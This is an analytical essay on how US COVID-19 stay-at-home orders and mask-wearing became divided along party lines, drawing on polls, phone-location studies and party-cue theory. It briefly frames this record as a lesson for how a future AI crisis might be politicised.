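# How COVID-19 Measures Split Along Party Lines, and What That Suggests About an AI Crisis

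## How a new issue divides the parties: terms and the pandemic's timeline

The COVID-19 pandemic reached the United States in January 2020 and eventually killed more than a million Americans. For a few weeks that spring, Republican and Democratic officeholders backed much the same emergency measures. By summer their supporters disagreed about how dangerous the virus was, whether to wear a mask, which drugs worked and whether schools should open, and in 2021 they also disagreed about vaccines. People in other countries argued over the same measures, but their politics was usually a much weaker predictor of their behavior.

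*The Costs of Polarizing a Pandemic* (Van Bavel, Pretus and colleagues, 2023), a review in Perspectives on Psychological Science, found a political divide in every phase of the American pandemic: in judgments of risk, social distancing, mask-wearing and vaccination. It also concluded that the death toll was largely preventable and due in large part to polarization. There is good evidence that Republicans and Democrats behaved differently, but much weaker evidence on how many people died because of it. *Polarization and health-related behaviors and outcomes during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Ipekci, Filsinger and colleagues, 2025) screened 2,021 articles for studies that measured polarization itself, not just party membership, and kept nine. Each of the nine covered a single period, so they cannot show what caused what. Four linked higher political polarization to lower vaccine uptake or willingness,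 and results for other precautions were mixed. The only study of deaths, across 165 European regions, found no clear association with polarization.

People who worry about risks from AI study this record because they can imagine the same sequence repeating. An AI crisis is a sudden and widely noticed harm or near-harm from AI that brings calls for emergency government action. It would probably involve frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the moment. The public would face a technical question on which most people have no settled view. Officials would have to rely on a small group of experts, some of whom would be wrong at first, and ask for burdensome measures before everyone could see the harm. The country was in roughly this position in early March 2020. If party leaders took opposite sides in the first week, half the country might reject a measure for reasons unrelated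 to whether it worked. President Trump called AI risk a "hoax" in September 2026, which made this worry less hypothetical.

### The pandemic in dates

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, dates the first known cluster of patients, in the Chinese city of Wuhan, to 12 December 2019. The United States reported its first confirmed case on 21 January 2020 and restricted travel from China on 2 February. The World Health Organization declared a pandemic on 11 March, and Trump declared a national emergency two days later. The federal emergency ended on 11 May 2023, according to History.com's *COVID-19 Pandemic*.

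A stay-at-home order, commonly called a lockdown, is a government order to stay home except for essential purposes. A mandate is a rule, set by law or by an employer, that requires something such as vaccination and carries a penalty for refusal.

| Measure | Main dates |
|---|---|
| School closures | Ohio's governor orders a statewide closure on 12 March 2020 and other states follow within days; many districts still teach partly online in 2021 |
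| Stay-at-home orders | California issues the first statewide order on 19 March 2020; most states have lifted theirs by June |
| Hydroxychloroquine and ivermectin | Trump promotes hydroxychloroquine from 19 March 2020; the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorizes emergency use on 28 March and withdraws it on 15 June; demand for ivermectin surges in 2021 |
| Masks | The CDC recommends face coverings for the public on 3 April 2020, having earlier advised against them |
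| Vaccines | The Trump administration announces Operation Warp Speed, its programme to fund and speed up vaccines, on 15 May 2020; the FDA authorizes the first vaccine on 11 December; every adult is eligible by 19 April 2021 |
| Vaccine mandates | President Biden announces a vaccinate-or-test rule for large employers on 9 September 2021; the Supreme Court blocks it on 13 January 2022 |

### Gaps, cues and badges

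A partisan gap is the difference between Republicans and Democrats on one question or behaviour, normally in percentage points. Social Science Space's *Societal Polarization and COVID-19* (2020) quotes Pew Research Center data showing that in March 2020, 59% of Democratic voters and 33% of Republicans saw the virus as a major threat to the US population, a gap of 26 points.

This gap is also only in opinion. The parties can differ more or less in behaviour than in opinion, since people do not control everything they do, so a narrow gap in behaviour is weak evidence that people agree. In *When can individual partisanship be tempered?*, Canes-Wrone, Rothwell and Makridis (2026) used a Gallup panel of 54,216 adults that ran from March 2020 to September 2021. They estimate that in May 2020 Democrats were only about 2 points more likely than Republicans to work remotely, most likely because few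 workers had much say. Rules can also hide disagreement. In *A tale of two pandemics*, which used a survey with 13,334 responses, Fan, Orhun and Turjeman (2023) found that people who expected a more severe illness were at first more likely to wear a mask, but that this link disappeared as mask mandates came in.

Political scientists use "polarization" to mean two things. Issue polarization means that the parties' supporters move apart on a policy question. Ipekci and colleagues, who call it political polarization, say researchers usually measure it by asking people where they stand and calculating the distance between the party averages. Affective polarization is dislike and distrust of the other party's supporters, whatever the policy question. Researchers often measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate how warmly they feel towards each party. Someone who gives their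 own party 80 and the other party 20 scores 60, the difference between the two ratings. Either kind of polarization can occur without the other. For example, neighbours can disagree about closing schools without disliking or distrusting each other.

An elite cue is a signal from a politician, party or media figure that tells supporters what position to take. A counter-party cue goes against what people expect the speaker's party to say, and there is some evidence that it works differently. When Republican governors restricted gatherings in March 2020, Canes-Wrone and colleagues found, approval of the state's response rose by 19 points among Democrats and did not fall among Republicans. (Gallup asked that question only until 2 April, so the result covers the first weeks and nothing later.)

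Finally, an identity marker is a behaviour or belief that shows others which political side a person is on. Wearing a mask takes little sacrifice and everyone can see it, whereas staying at home takes a lot and hardly anyone notices. Once vaccines became widely available in spring 2021, the partisan gap in isolating fell from over 30 points to less than half that, while the gap in mask-wearing, never above 29 points until then, grew to between 42 and 50. The masking result held in states that kept a mask mandate into the summer. Health risk alone doesn't easily explain why the two gaps moved in opposite directions, but the visibility of masks explains it fairly well.

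### How a new issue becomes partisan

The standard theory of party cues comes from the political scientist John Zaller, whose 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* starts by observing that politics raises more issues than most people can study. Many people instead adopt the positions of the political figures they trust most. In Zaller's Receive-Accept-Sample model, people receive political messages in proportion to the attention they pay to politics. They accept messages from their own side and tend to resist those they recognize as coming from the other. When asked for an opinion, they answer from whichever accepted messages come to mind first.

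Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare set out two predictions that follow from this. If leaders agree, support for their position rises with political knowledge, because the best-informed people have heard the message most often. If leaders disagree, the best-informed people divide the most, contrary to the common hope that an informed public would converge.

For COVID-19, the sequence begins when the disease appeared and, as Canes-Wrone and colleagues point out, nobody had long-standing beliefs or habits about it. Then leaders took positions. At a rally in February 2020, Trump accused the Democrats of "politicizing the coronavirus". *Politicization of COVID-19 health-protective behaviors in the United States* (Stroebe, vanDellen and colleagues, 2021) recounts that on 26 February he compared the virus to a regular flu and described it as under control.

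Supporters' behaviour split soon afterwards. Fan and colleagues tracked location data from more than 35 million smartphones and found no difference in movement between Democratic and Republican counties during February. A difference appeared in early March and then barely changed for eleven months. The share of phones that left home on a given day differed by about 4.5 points between a county near the Republican end of the range and one near the Democratic end. By comparison, the national share fell by only 6.8 points between early February and the summer, from 74.6% to 67.8%.

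The split appears at a slightly different date in their survey. In early April, Democrats and Republicans reported avoiding friends and gatherings at nearly the same rate, and the gap opened only towards the end of that month. Many states had stay-at-home orders in force in early April, which probably made the answers more similar. Anyone who relied on surveys from those weeks would have seen more unity than the phone data showed.

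In the last step, the position becomes a party badge, so holding it shows loyalty and dropping it looks like defection. *Political Identity Over Personal Impact* describes a feedback loop in which attitudes harden and pull leaders and voters further apart. By early May 2020, in an ABC News/Ipsos poll that it cites, 92% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans opposed reopening the economy immediately. After that, the gaps changed differently for different behaviours. Gadarian, Van Bavel and colleagues (2024), in *Political Polarization Harms Public Health*, write that the gaps in distancing and vaccination widened over the pandemic. That is too general for distancing, because the phone data stayed steady and the gap in isolating shrank after the vaccines.

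There is quite good evidence from outside the pandemic that cues cause opinions and do not just accompany them. Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, points to the Vietnam War. Between 1964 and 1966, moderately informed liberals became more supportive of the war, in line with the dominant message of the time, while highly informed liberals turned against it, having picked up a newer and fainter antiwar message. If liberals had just reasoned their way to a conclusion, the two groups should have moved in the same direction. Views of the federal budget deficit are another case. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to call the deficit very important in 2007, under George W. Bush, but Republicans were more likely to do so in 2011, under Barack Obama. In both years, the best-informed partisans differed most.

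James Druckman, Erik Peterson and Rune Slothuus ran experiments on opinions about oil drilling and immigration for *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation*. When the parties looked far apart, people gave more weight to party endorsements and less to the substance of the arguments, and they became more confident in the opinions they formed that way.

The causal evidence on COVID-19 itself is patchier. Canes-Wrone and colleagues cite experiments in which partisan endorsements did not significantly change attitudes to pandemic policies. They also cite a study of the Conservative Political Action Conference in March 2020, whose organizers announced that attendees had been near an infected person. People in more conservative counties cut their movement more after that announcement. It might have acted as a cue from trusted figures or just made the virus feel close.

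Zaller has also withdrawn part of the original theory. In his 1992 book, he gave science-minded experts a leading role in starting new partisan issues, but in his 2012 essay he gives that role mostly to interest groups, activists and ambitious politicians. He adds that leaders often anticipate what voters will later punish. John F. Kennedy, for example, privately thought the war in Vietnam was hopeless but believed that voters would vote out a president who lost the country to communism. When leaders act this way, their cues are partly guesses about what their supporters already want. On issues people feel deeply about, such as abortion, some change their party rather than their opinion.

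### Values, exposure and media

Besides party cues, three other explanations could account for the gap, and each predicts a different pattern. If long-standing values produced it, conservatives should have taken fewer precautions than liberals in most countries, and the same party should have worried more in each epidemic. If local exposure to the virus produced it, the gap should disappear among people who faced the same outbreak. If media produced it, people of the same party who watched different programmes should have behaved differently.

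The values explanation is appealing because Republicans tend to put more weight on personal liberty and economic activity, and less on the word of government experts, and the emergency measures conflicted with all of these preferences. Stroebe and colleagues tested it by comparing 10,923 people in the United States with 51,986 in 114 other countries. More conservative Americans wore masks less, with a correlation of -0.28 (zero would mean no relationship), compared with 0.04 elsewhere. For willingness to take a vaccine, the correlations were -0.32 in the United States and -0.07 elsewhere. However, several associations in Canada and Serbia resembled the American ones, and the survey placed people on an economic left-right scale, which is a poor measure of attachment to liberty. Only a fraction of the participants answered the later questions about masks.

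The values explanation also fits poorly with the Ebola outbreak during Obama's presidency, when Republicans were the more concerned party, according to research from the Voter Study Group. But the parties did not trade places on masks after Biden took office in January 2021, which is evidence against the idea that people simply worry more about disease when the other party holds the White House.

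Values may still matter indirectly, if leaders choose positions they expect their supporters to like. Deference to experts can also change, since it depends partly on how well the experts perform, and the CDC reversed its guidance on masks in the first weeks of the pandemic.

The virus struck Democratic cities such as New York, Seattle and Detroit early, so exposure differed by party. Fan and colleagues therefore adjusted for local cases, deaths and population density, and the gap remained. Even among people over 65 or with a dangerous medical condition, who had the most to lose, Democrats were about 10 points more likely than Republicans to avoid seeing friends. But Barbalat and Franck (2022), in *Association of Republican partisanship with US citizens’ mobility*, found that people in Republican areas moved around more as the rules tightened but less as deaths rose. Exposure therefore does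 not account for the split, but it did limit the effect of party on behavior.

The clearest evidence of the media's influence comes from within one network, Fox News. Early in 2020 its host Tucker Carlson stressed how severe the disease was, while another host, Sean Hannity, played it down. Brookings' *Politics is wrecking America's pandemic response* describes a study by Leonardo Bursztyn and co-authors, which found that Hannity's viewers took longer to change their behaviour than otherwise similar Carlson viewers, and that counties with more Hannity viewers later had more infections. Differences in party or values between the two audiences can hardly explain this.

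Levin, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *The political polarization of COVID-19 treatments among physicians and laypeople*, found that critical care physicians also split by ideology over treatments, despite their medical training. Their views varied with their preferences in partisan cable news, but not with their exposure to research.

Media may not be a rival to the cue explanation. Hannity is a media figure whom viewers trust, so his broadcasts are elite cues by definition, and most people hear politicians through a media outlet. Fan and colleagues also report that the partisan gap was small, and often statistically undetectable, among people who regularly used news from both sides, a group that included over 40% of each party. Using both may have reduced the gap, or people who choose to do so may have been less partisan to begin with. A survey of this design cannot separate the two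 explanations.

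## Stay-at-home orders and the cross-party weeks of spring 2020

In March 2020 Congress passed two large relief laws with very little opposition. The Families First Coronavirus Response Act, which paid for free testing, food aid and unemployment benefits, passed the House by 363 votes to 40. It then passed the Senate by 90 to 8 (Senate Democrats, *Roll call vote on passage of H.R.6201 Families First Coronavirus Response Act*, 2020). On 25 March the Senate passed the CARES Act, a $2.2 trillion package for households, businesses and hospitals, by 96 to 0. The House approved it two days later by voice vote, which does not record individual votes, but *House passes $2.2 trillion rescue package, rushes it to Trump* (Taylor, Fram and Kellman, 2020) reported that strong majorities of both parties supported it.

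The parties disagreed over unemployment benefits minutes before the 96 to 0 vote. Senators split 48 to 48 on a Republican amendment to stop benefits from exceeding a worker's previous wages, and only three crossed party lines. The amendment needed 60 votes and failed, and then everyone present voted for the package. Both roll calls are in the Congressional Record's *Middle Class Health Benefits Tax Repeal Act of 2019* (2020), which has the title of an older bill that the Senate reused.

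Relief was also fairly easy to agree on. In early April, 79% of voters approved of the package, according to Quinnipiac University's *Fauci, Governors Get Highest Marks for Response to Coronavirus* (2020). A senator could vote for it because he or she feared the virus, or only feared a recession. People had to give up much more under stay-at-home orders, so the orders are a better test of whether the parties agreed.

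### Federal guidance and state orders

On 16 March the White House issued guidance called "15 Days to Slow the Spread", in which it asked Americans to avoid groups of more than ten, school their children at home and stop eating out (Lemire, Taylor and Colvin, 2020, *U.S. tells older people to stay home, all ages to avoid crowds*). Trump had compared the virus to flu less than three weeks earlier, so the guidance came close to a counter-party cue.

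The guidance in the White House's *The President's Coronavirus Guidelines for America* was voluntary, and its first instruction was to follow state and local authorities. FedSmith (2020) reported that Anthony Fauci, who directed the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, described the guidance as a 15-day trial that officials would then reconsider, although Trump said the outbreak itself might last into July or August. On 29 March Trump extended the guidance to the end of April.

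Governors therefore made the binding decisions. California's Democratic governor moved first, but Republican governors in Ohio, Massachusetts and Maryland also acted early. Most states had an order by early April. The few that never issued one, such as Iowa and South Dakota, had Republican governors. *Pandemic Politics* (Adolph et al., 2021) compared when the fifty states adopted five kinds of distancing policy. Other things being equal, Republican governors acted later, and so did governors of states with more Trump supporters.

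Governors' advice differed by party even more than their orders did. *Political partisanship influences behavioral responses to governors' recommendations for COVID-19 prevention* (Grossman, Kim and colleagues, 2020) records when each governor first urged people on Twitter to stay at home. By 21 March, 16 Democratic governors and 4 Republican governors had done so. The median Democratic governor gave this advice six or seven days before issuing a stay-at-home order, and the median Republican one day before.

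Using phone-location data from 3,100 counties, Grossman and colleagues estimate that governors' advice to stay home added about 10 minutes a day to the time the median phone spent there, roughly as much as the order that followed. Democratic and Republican counties responded about equally to Democratic governors. Under Republican governors, time at home rose by 28.6 minutes in the median Democratic county and by 3.7 minutes in the median Republican one. So a Republican governor who broke with the national party's tone mostly persuaded Democrats. Some of those Democrats may have been waiting for advice that people in other states already had, and county averages can't show which individuals stayed at home.

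### Polls in March and April

Polls from these weeks consistently found that most Republicans supported the restrictions, but they differ a lot on how far Republican support trailed Democratic support. Pew Research Center (2020) surveyed 11,537 adults from 19 to 24 March, and the Survey Center on American Life (2020) also polled in March. The April polls are Quinnipiac's and four reported by news outlets: AP-NORC in The Washington Times (2020), the Kaiser Family Foundation (KFF) on KQED, Reuters/Ipsos in The Hill's *Poll*, and HuffPost/YouGov in PolitiFact. The PolitiFact article also gives Quinnipiac's figures by party.

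| Poll | Position | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuffPost/YouGov, April (PolitiFact) | State stay-at-home orders are the right decision | 87% | 82% | 5 |
| Pew Research Center, 19–24 March | Closing schools has been necessary | 94% | 85% | 9 |
| Pew Research Center, 19–24 March | Closing most businesses is necessary | 81% | 61% | 20 |
| AP-NORC, 16–20 April (The Washington Times) | People should have to stay at home except for essential errands | 91% | 70% | 21 |
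| Quinnipiac, 2–6 April (PolitiFact) | There should be a national stay-at-home order | 95% | 68% | 27 |
| Survey Center on American Life, March | Safety comes first, even if businesses stay shut for longer | 93% | 63% | 30 |
| KFF, April (KQED) | Stay-at-home orders are worthwhile, not an unnecessary burden | 94% | 61% | 33 |
| Reuters/Ipsos, April (The Hill) | Orders should stay until health officials say it is safe | 88% | 55% | 33 |

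The gap ranges from 5 points to 33 within about five weeks, so much of the variation probably comes from differences between the questions. The two smallest gaps come from questions about whether a measure was right or necessary at that moment. The three largest come from questions that mentioned the economy, the burden or how long the measure should last. Someone could easily think in early April that the governor was right to close restaurants and still want them open in May. The level of agreement reported for spring 2020 therefore depends partly on which poll is quoted.

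### Evidence against an early consensus

Party leaders had taken different positions on the coronavirus before the first stay-at-home order. At a rally in South Carolina on February 28, Trump accused Democrats of politicizing the virus. He also called his impeachment a hoax and added, "this is their new hoax". Many critics took him to mean the virus, but Trump said the next day that he meant the Democrats' attempt to blame him for it. The Washington Post's fact-checker later faulted a Biden campaign video for splicing the speech so that Trump seemed to call the virus itself a hoax.

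Trump's account of the sentence is more plausible, because the sentence comes straight after the complaint about Democrats. But even on that reading, it was a harmful elite cue. Supporters heard alarm about the virus described as a Democratic tactic two weeks before Trump asked them to share the alarm.

Members of Congress also differed by party in what they said. *Elusive Consensus* (Jon Green and co-authors, 2020) analyzed 30,887 tweets about the pandemic that members of both chambers sent in the first months of 2020. A computer program given only a tweet's text and date identified the author's party correctly 76% of the time. Always guessing "Democrat" would have been right more than half the time, because Democrats tweeted more about the virus overall. Democrats wrote more about public health and workers, and Republicans more about China and businesses. Members could differ in emphasis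 and still give the same advice, since a politician can blame China and also tell people to stay at home.

The public's behaviour is stronger evidence of an early party divide. *Partisanship, health behavior, and policy attitudes in the early stages* (Gadarian, Goodman and Pepinsky, 2021) reports a survey of 3,000 adults from 20 to 23 March, in the middle of the 15 days. The researchers asked about 38 behaviours, worries and policy views, and adjusted the answers for age, sex, race, income, education, marital status, state and how urban the county was. Most people (77%) said they were avoiding gatherings, but Democrats were 17 points more likely than Republicans to avoid contact with others, 12 points more likely to avoid gatherings and 9 points more likely to wash their hands more often. Income and education mostly made less difference than party. The researchers also used a statistical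 procedure to pick the best predictors of each outcome from 87 candidates. It picked being a Democrat for 31 of the 38 outcomes and having only a high school education, the next most frequent choice, for 17.

But Republicans were more willing than Democrats to restrict international travel, and Gadarian and colleagues found no partisan gap on limiting domestic travel or on letting state governments lead. The survey relied on people's own accounts of their behavior, so some Democrats may have exaggerated their caution and some Republicans may have understated theirs. It also cannot show that party caused the differences.

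A second set of surveys shows something closer to a consensus. *The Emergent Partisan Gap in Social Distancing*, by Fleming-Wood, Margalit and Schaffner, used tracking polls in which Data for Progress, a progressive polling organization, asked about six precautions almost every week. It found a small partisan gap in March, almost none in April and a clear one from May. By early June, Democrats were 15% more likely to report avoiding crowded places and 16% more likely to report avoiding physical contact. On a scale combining the six precautions, Republicans in May and June scored 14 points lower than Democrats after adjustment for age, sex, race, education, state, type of area and whether they knew someone who had caught the virus.

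They attribute the larger gap that Gadarian and colleagues found in March to the many Republican politicians who had not yet acknowledged the threat. This is only partly convincing, because Trump had already declared an emergency and issued the guidance by then. The scale may also partly explain why the gap nearly disappeared in April. Answers bunched near the top that month, partly because so many people in both parties had started wearing masks, and differences are hard to see when almost everyone scores high.

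Phone location data showed a partisan gap in movement throughout these weeks. In *Polarization and public health*, Allcott, Boxell and colleagues (2020) used data from about 45 million devices to count visits to shops, restaurants and other public places. They compared a strongly Republican county, where Trump won about 81% of the vote in 2016, with a more Democratic one, where he won about 41%; the two were near opposite ends of the range. Like Fan and colleagues, they found no significant difference in February. The Republican county had 11.5% more visits in the week of 6 April, when people were staying at home the most, and 15.2% more in the week of 11 May. These estimates adjust for state policy, population density, local cases and deaths, and other factors.

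The partisan gap is smaller when measured against visits in late January. By the week of 6 April, total visits had fallen by 64%, so an extra 11.5% of the remaining visits was only about 4% of the January level. By the week of 11 May, when visits had partly recovered, the gap was between 7% and 8% of the January level. People in strongly Republican counties therefore stayed at home in April nearly as much as people in Democratic ones. It is fair to call April a period of broad compliance, but the partisan gap never closed, and it almost doubled in the five weeks after 6 April.

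### What ended the agreement

In late March Trump talked of reopening the country by Easter, 12 April, but he then extended the federal distancing guidance. On 15 April protesters blocked the streets around Michigan's capitol with their cars, and similar protests followed in Pennsylvania and other states. On 16 April the White House published criteria for reopening in phases. The next day Trump posted "LIBERATE MINNESOTA!" and then the same about Michigan and Virginia. All three states had Democratic governors.

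Some of the split came before those posts. The AP-NORC poll of 16 to 20 April found that 36% of Republicans strongly favoured requiring people to stay at home, down from 51% in late March. Interviews began the day before the posts, and the drop built up over three weeks, so the posts can hardly account for all of it. The protests certainly began before the posts, and they were unpopular. In a CBS News/YouGov poll of 20 to 22 April, 62% of Americans opposed the protesters. HuffPost reported during the protests that 77% of Republicans still called the state orders the right decision.

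Trump took up the cause of a loud minority when most Republicans still accepted the orders, and the surveys show Republicans' behaviour diverging from Democrats' in May. This sequence fits the theory of party cues quite well, and it also fits Zaller's later view that leaders partly anticipate what their supporters will want. None of these studies can separate the effect of Trump's posts from that of another few weeks at home.

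The governor's party began to matter too. According to The Washington Times, in late March 66% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans in states with Democratic governors approved of their state's response. Three weeks later, 80% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans did. In states with Republican governors the gap shrank, because Democrats' approval rose from 45% to 61% while Republicans' barely changed. Many of those states had issued their first stay-at-home orders in the meantime, which probably pleased Democrats.

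People also had reasons to be impatient without anyone prompting them. The outbreak was very uneven. Over March, counties that had voted for Hillary Clinton in 2016 averaged 57 confirmed cases and those that had voted for Trump averaged fewer than 3, according to data from Grossman and colleagues. Much of that difference comes from population, but a statewide order still applied equally to a rural county with no known cases and a city with full hospitals. Some rules were hard to defend even in cities. Michigan's order of 9 April, for example, made large stores close their garden sections. People who blame the experts and governors for the split have a reasonable case here.

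As with Fan and colleagues' phone data, though, local conditions can't explain most of the gap in behaviour. Fleming-Wood and colleagues found the gap in urban, suburban and rural areas, and in early May it was 14 points in the cities. It also emerged in states that did not begin to reopen until June, so Republicans there were becoming less cautious while the rules were still in force.

Job losses explain less of the demand to reopen than their scale suggests. In early April, a third of voters told Quinnipiac that someone in their household had lost a job or been furloughed, and 42% that someone had lost hours or pay. But only 12% of Republicans called their own finances "not so good" or "poor", compared with 35% of Democrats. If personal hardship had driven the demand to reopen, Democrats should have been more impatient than Republicans. *Political Beliefs and Legitimacy of Government Restrictions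 During the COVID-19 Pandemic* also reports a study of 6,383 adults in which party predicted support for restrictions better than the loss of a job or wages did. Republicans may have worried more about the national economy than about their own households, but these questions did not measure that.

Time probably mattered too. Barbalat and Franck found that people in Republican areas moved around more as the weeks passed, apart from the effects of rules and deaths. Officials had first asked people to follow federal guidance for 15 days. By the end of April people had followed it for more than six weeks, and many did not know when the guidance would end.

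### Agreement on the threat or on the first response

The best evidence on this comes from a survey that Allcott and colleagues ran from 4 to 7 April, close to the peak of compliance. Strong Democrats said they had cut their contact with other people by 72%, and strong Republicans by 68%. Their beliefs were further apart. Strong Democrats put the chance of catching the virus within a month, without any distancing, at 60.5% on average, and strong Republicans at 49.6%. Asked how many new cases the country would confirm in April, strong Democrats predicted about 231,000 and strong Republicans about 174,000. (The real number was over 800,000, so both were far too low.)

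People sometimes give partisan answers they don't believe, so the researchers told a random half of the sample that ten of them would win up to $100, depending on how accurate their prediction was. This did not shrink the partisan gap. The incentive was small, since each person had only about a 1% chance of being picked, but incentives reduced the gap on an openly political question in the same study. So the two parties' supporters probably held different beliefs about the virus. In Quinnipiac's poll from the same days, Democrats were almost twice as likely as Republicans to be "very concerned" that they or someone they knew would catch it.

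Republicans and Democrats therefore agreed much more about the first response than about the threat. Most people in both parties thought the virus was dangerous enough to justify a few weeks of closures, particularly when the president and their governor were asking for them. Supporting months of closures required a stronger belief in the danger, or more trust in the people describing it, and fewer Republicans had either.

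## Masks

Stay-at-home orders lost Republican support partly because they were so burdensome. A cloth mask costs very little, and wearing one doesn't require anyone to close a shop or give up a wage. Masks also had not been a partisan issue in the United States, where few people outside hospitals wore them before 2020. If the burden of the earlier measures was the main problem, the parties should have agreed about masks fairly easily.

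Milosh, Painter and colleagues (2020) chose to study masks in *Unmasking Partisanship* because wearing one involves no trade-off between jobs and infections, which someone who refuses to stay at home may be weighing. They therefore think a partisan gap in mask-wearing is more likely to come from politics itself. That goes a little too far, since people can also refuse a mask because it is uncomfortable or because they resent being told to wear one, but mask-wearing is still a cleaner test of political influence than anything from March 2020.

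### The advice against masks and its reversal

On 29 February 2020, Surgeon General Jerome Adams told Americans on Twitter to "STOP BUYING MASKS!" He wrote in a single sentence that masks did not stop the general public from catching the virus and that communities would be at risk if health workers could not get them. 10News reported that the CDC then recommended masks only for people with symptoms, health workers and people caring for the sick.

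The shortage was real, and researchers had not agreed that masks would help the public. Milosh and colleagues quote doctors who in May 2020 still attributed much of the demand for widespread masking to anxiety. But Adams could have said that the evidence was weak and that hospitals needed the supply first. Instead, he said flatly that masks didn't work for the public, and many readers must have wondered why nurses needed them. He didn't explain in the tweet that nurses spend hours close to infected patients and know how to fit a mask. His tweet is one of the best examples for people who blame the experts for the later split.

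The CDC reversed its advice on 3 April, and Trump announced the change himself. According to the White House transcript, *Remarks by President Trump, Vice President Pence*, he explained that people without symptoms were spreading the virus more than scientists had thought, and that the CDC now advised cloth face coverings. He called the measure voluntary five times in his opening remarks and said, "I don't think I'm going to be doing it." His stated reason was appearance. Good Morning America's *Coronavirus government response updates* quotes him saying that he could not see himself in a mask behind the Resolute Desk, greeting "presidents, prime ministers, dictators, kings, queens". Melania Trump, meanwhile, was asking people to take mask-wearing seriously. PBS's *White House, CDC to recommend Americans cover faces when outside* reports that officials admitted the White House's messages had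 at times been confusing.

Trump's cue was mild, and he said that wearing masks would "probably" be good. But his supporters heard the advice to wear masks and his refusal to wear one at almost the same time, so no survey could measure how Republicans would have responded to the advice alone. Canes-Wrone and colleagues estimate that when Gallup first asked about masks that spring, Democrats were already about 17 percentage points more likely than Republicans to have worn one in the past week. Earlier outbreaks in Democratic cities probably caused some of this gap, and nobody can say how much of it Trump caused.

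Snopes' *Did the US Surgeon General Recommend the Public Not Wear Masks?* (2020) traced how Adams's early advice against masks spread again online in April and May, after he had changed his mind. Nino Vitale, a Republican state representative in Ohio, was among those who posted about it. In July Adams was still defending the change on television. "When we learn better, we do better," he said, as quoted in Axios' *Surgeon general defends reversal on face mask policy* (2020). The reversal probably also reduced trust in the health agencies somewhat.

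### Mask orders and the size of the gap

No state required masks at the start of April. New Jersey and New York soon did, and by August more than thirty states had some kind of mask order. Most Republican governors acted later and more hesitantly. In Ohio, Mike DeWine announced on 27 April that shoppers would have to wear masks, then withdrew the rule the next day because, he later said, people would not accept it. Greg Abbott of Texas stopped counties from fining people without masks in April, then issued a statewide order on 2 July as hospitals filled. Georgia's Brian Kemp sued Atlanta's leaders over the city's mask rule later that month.

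By May, 75% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans wore masks in public, according to *Yes, Wearing a Mask is Partisan Now* (Pepinsky, 2020). Estimates of the gap from early summer depend heavily on the question asked. Between 29 June and 5 July, 94% of Democrats and 46% of Republicans told Gallup that they wore a mask "always" or "very often" outside the home, a gap of 48 points. The gap was much smaller that year in Canes-Wrone and colleagues' Gallup panel, because respondents were asked only whether they had worn a mask at all in the past seven days. So most Republicans wore masks at least sometimes that summer, and the parties differed mainly in how often they wore them.

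Milosh and colleagues compared mask use across places, using survey answers collected from 250,000 people between 2 and 14 July. Trump's share of a county's 2016 vote accounted on its own for more than 36% of the variation in mask use between postal areas. The link held after they adjusted for cases, deaths, local mask orders, income, education, age, race and health. Trump's vote share also ranked first every time they used LASSO, a procedure that picks out the strongest predictors from a long list, ahead of local orders and the share of college graduates. The severity of the local outbreak was a weaker predictor.

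They also conclude that mask orders did not close the gap. Mask use was higher under orders only in places where Trump had won less than about 20% of the vote, and most people there wore masks anyway. This finding is weaker than the one about votes because the survey covers only two weeks, so it cannot compare behavior before and after an order. Officials may also have issued orders where too few people wore masks, which would hide any benefit. However, the fading link between expected illness and mask-wearing in Fan and colleagues' survey suggests that the orders did change behavior.

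A Republican governor's mask order might have had more effect than a Democrat's because it went against the governor's own party. But Canes-Wrone and colleagues' evidence on governors predates the first state mask orders and covers approval rather than behaviour.

### Trump's endorsement in July 2020

Trump changed his position on masks in three steps in July 2020. On 1 July he told Fox Business he was all for masks. On 11 July he wore one in public for the first time, while visiting wounded soldiers at Walter Reed, a military hospital near Washington. On 20 July he posted a photograph of himself in a mask and called wearing one patriotic. Leaders rarely reverse their public position this clearly in the middle of a crisis, so that month is the best available test of whether Trump's word affected behaviour.

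*When Political Pivots Shift Behaviors but Not Beliefs* (Konechni 2026, American Sociological Review) ran that test using the Understanding Coronavirus in America panel, in which the University of Southern California questioned the same several thousand adults about every two weeks. Its fixed-effects models compare each person's answers on different dates, so lasting differences between people, such as temperament or upbringing, cannot produce the result.

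Republicans wore masks more after the endorsement, which closed 40% of the existing gap with Democrats. The effect was larger among people more exposed to the early-summer rise in cases. The parties' behaviour converged this sharply at almost no other time in the pandemic. But Konechni found no matching change in beliefs about masks. As far as the survey could detect, Republicans who started wearing them were no more convinced that they worked.

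This fits poorly with the health belief model, a standard theory in public health. In that model, people take a precaution once they think that the threat is serious, that it could affect them and that the precaution works, so officials should persuade people first and expect the behaviour to follow. In July 2020, people changed their behaviour without being persuaded. Konechni argues that most leading theories of behaviour change would also have predicted a shift in belief.

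A survey of California voters, reported in Rutgers' *Researchers say political beliefs are shaping major behavioral differences*, is consistent with this. The share of Trump's supporters who called masks extremely effective was 37% in April and 38% in July. Among people who disapproved of Trump, it rose from 45% to 77%. The gap therefore grew from 8 points to 39 almost entirely because Trump's opponents changed their minds. They may have been following the new official advice, the new research or their own side's cues, but the survey doesn't show which.

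The identity marker idea offers a simple explanation of Konechni's result. If going without a mask had come to show loyalty to Trump, then Trump could remove that meaning by wearing one, and Republicans who were nervous about the virus could wear one without seeming disloyal, even if they had learned nothing new about masks. This explanation also fits the larger effect among people who had seen more of the summer outbreak, because they had the most reason to want permission to wear a mask.

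However, other events that July could also explain the increase in mask-wearing. Cases surged in Republican states, Texas and Alabama issued statewide mask orders, and Walmart began requiring masks in all its American stores on the same day that Trump called them patriotic. Such rules would raise mask-wearing without changing beliefs, and comparing the same people over time does not rule out the effects of events in the same weeks. Milosh and colleagues found that orders made little difference in Republican areas, which is some evidence against this explanation, but their survey ended on 14 July and did not cover the stores' rules.

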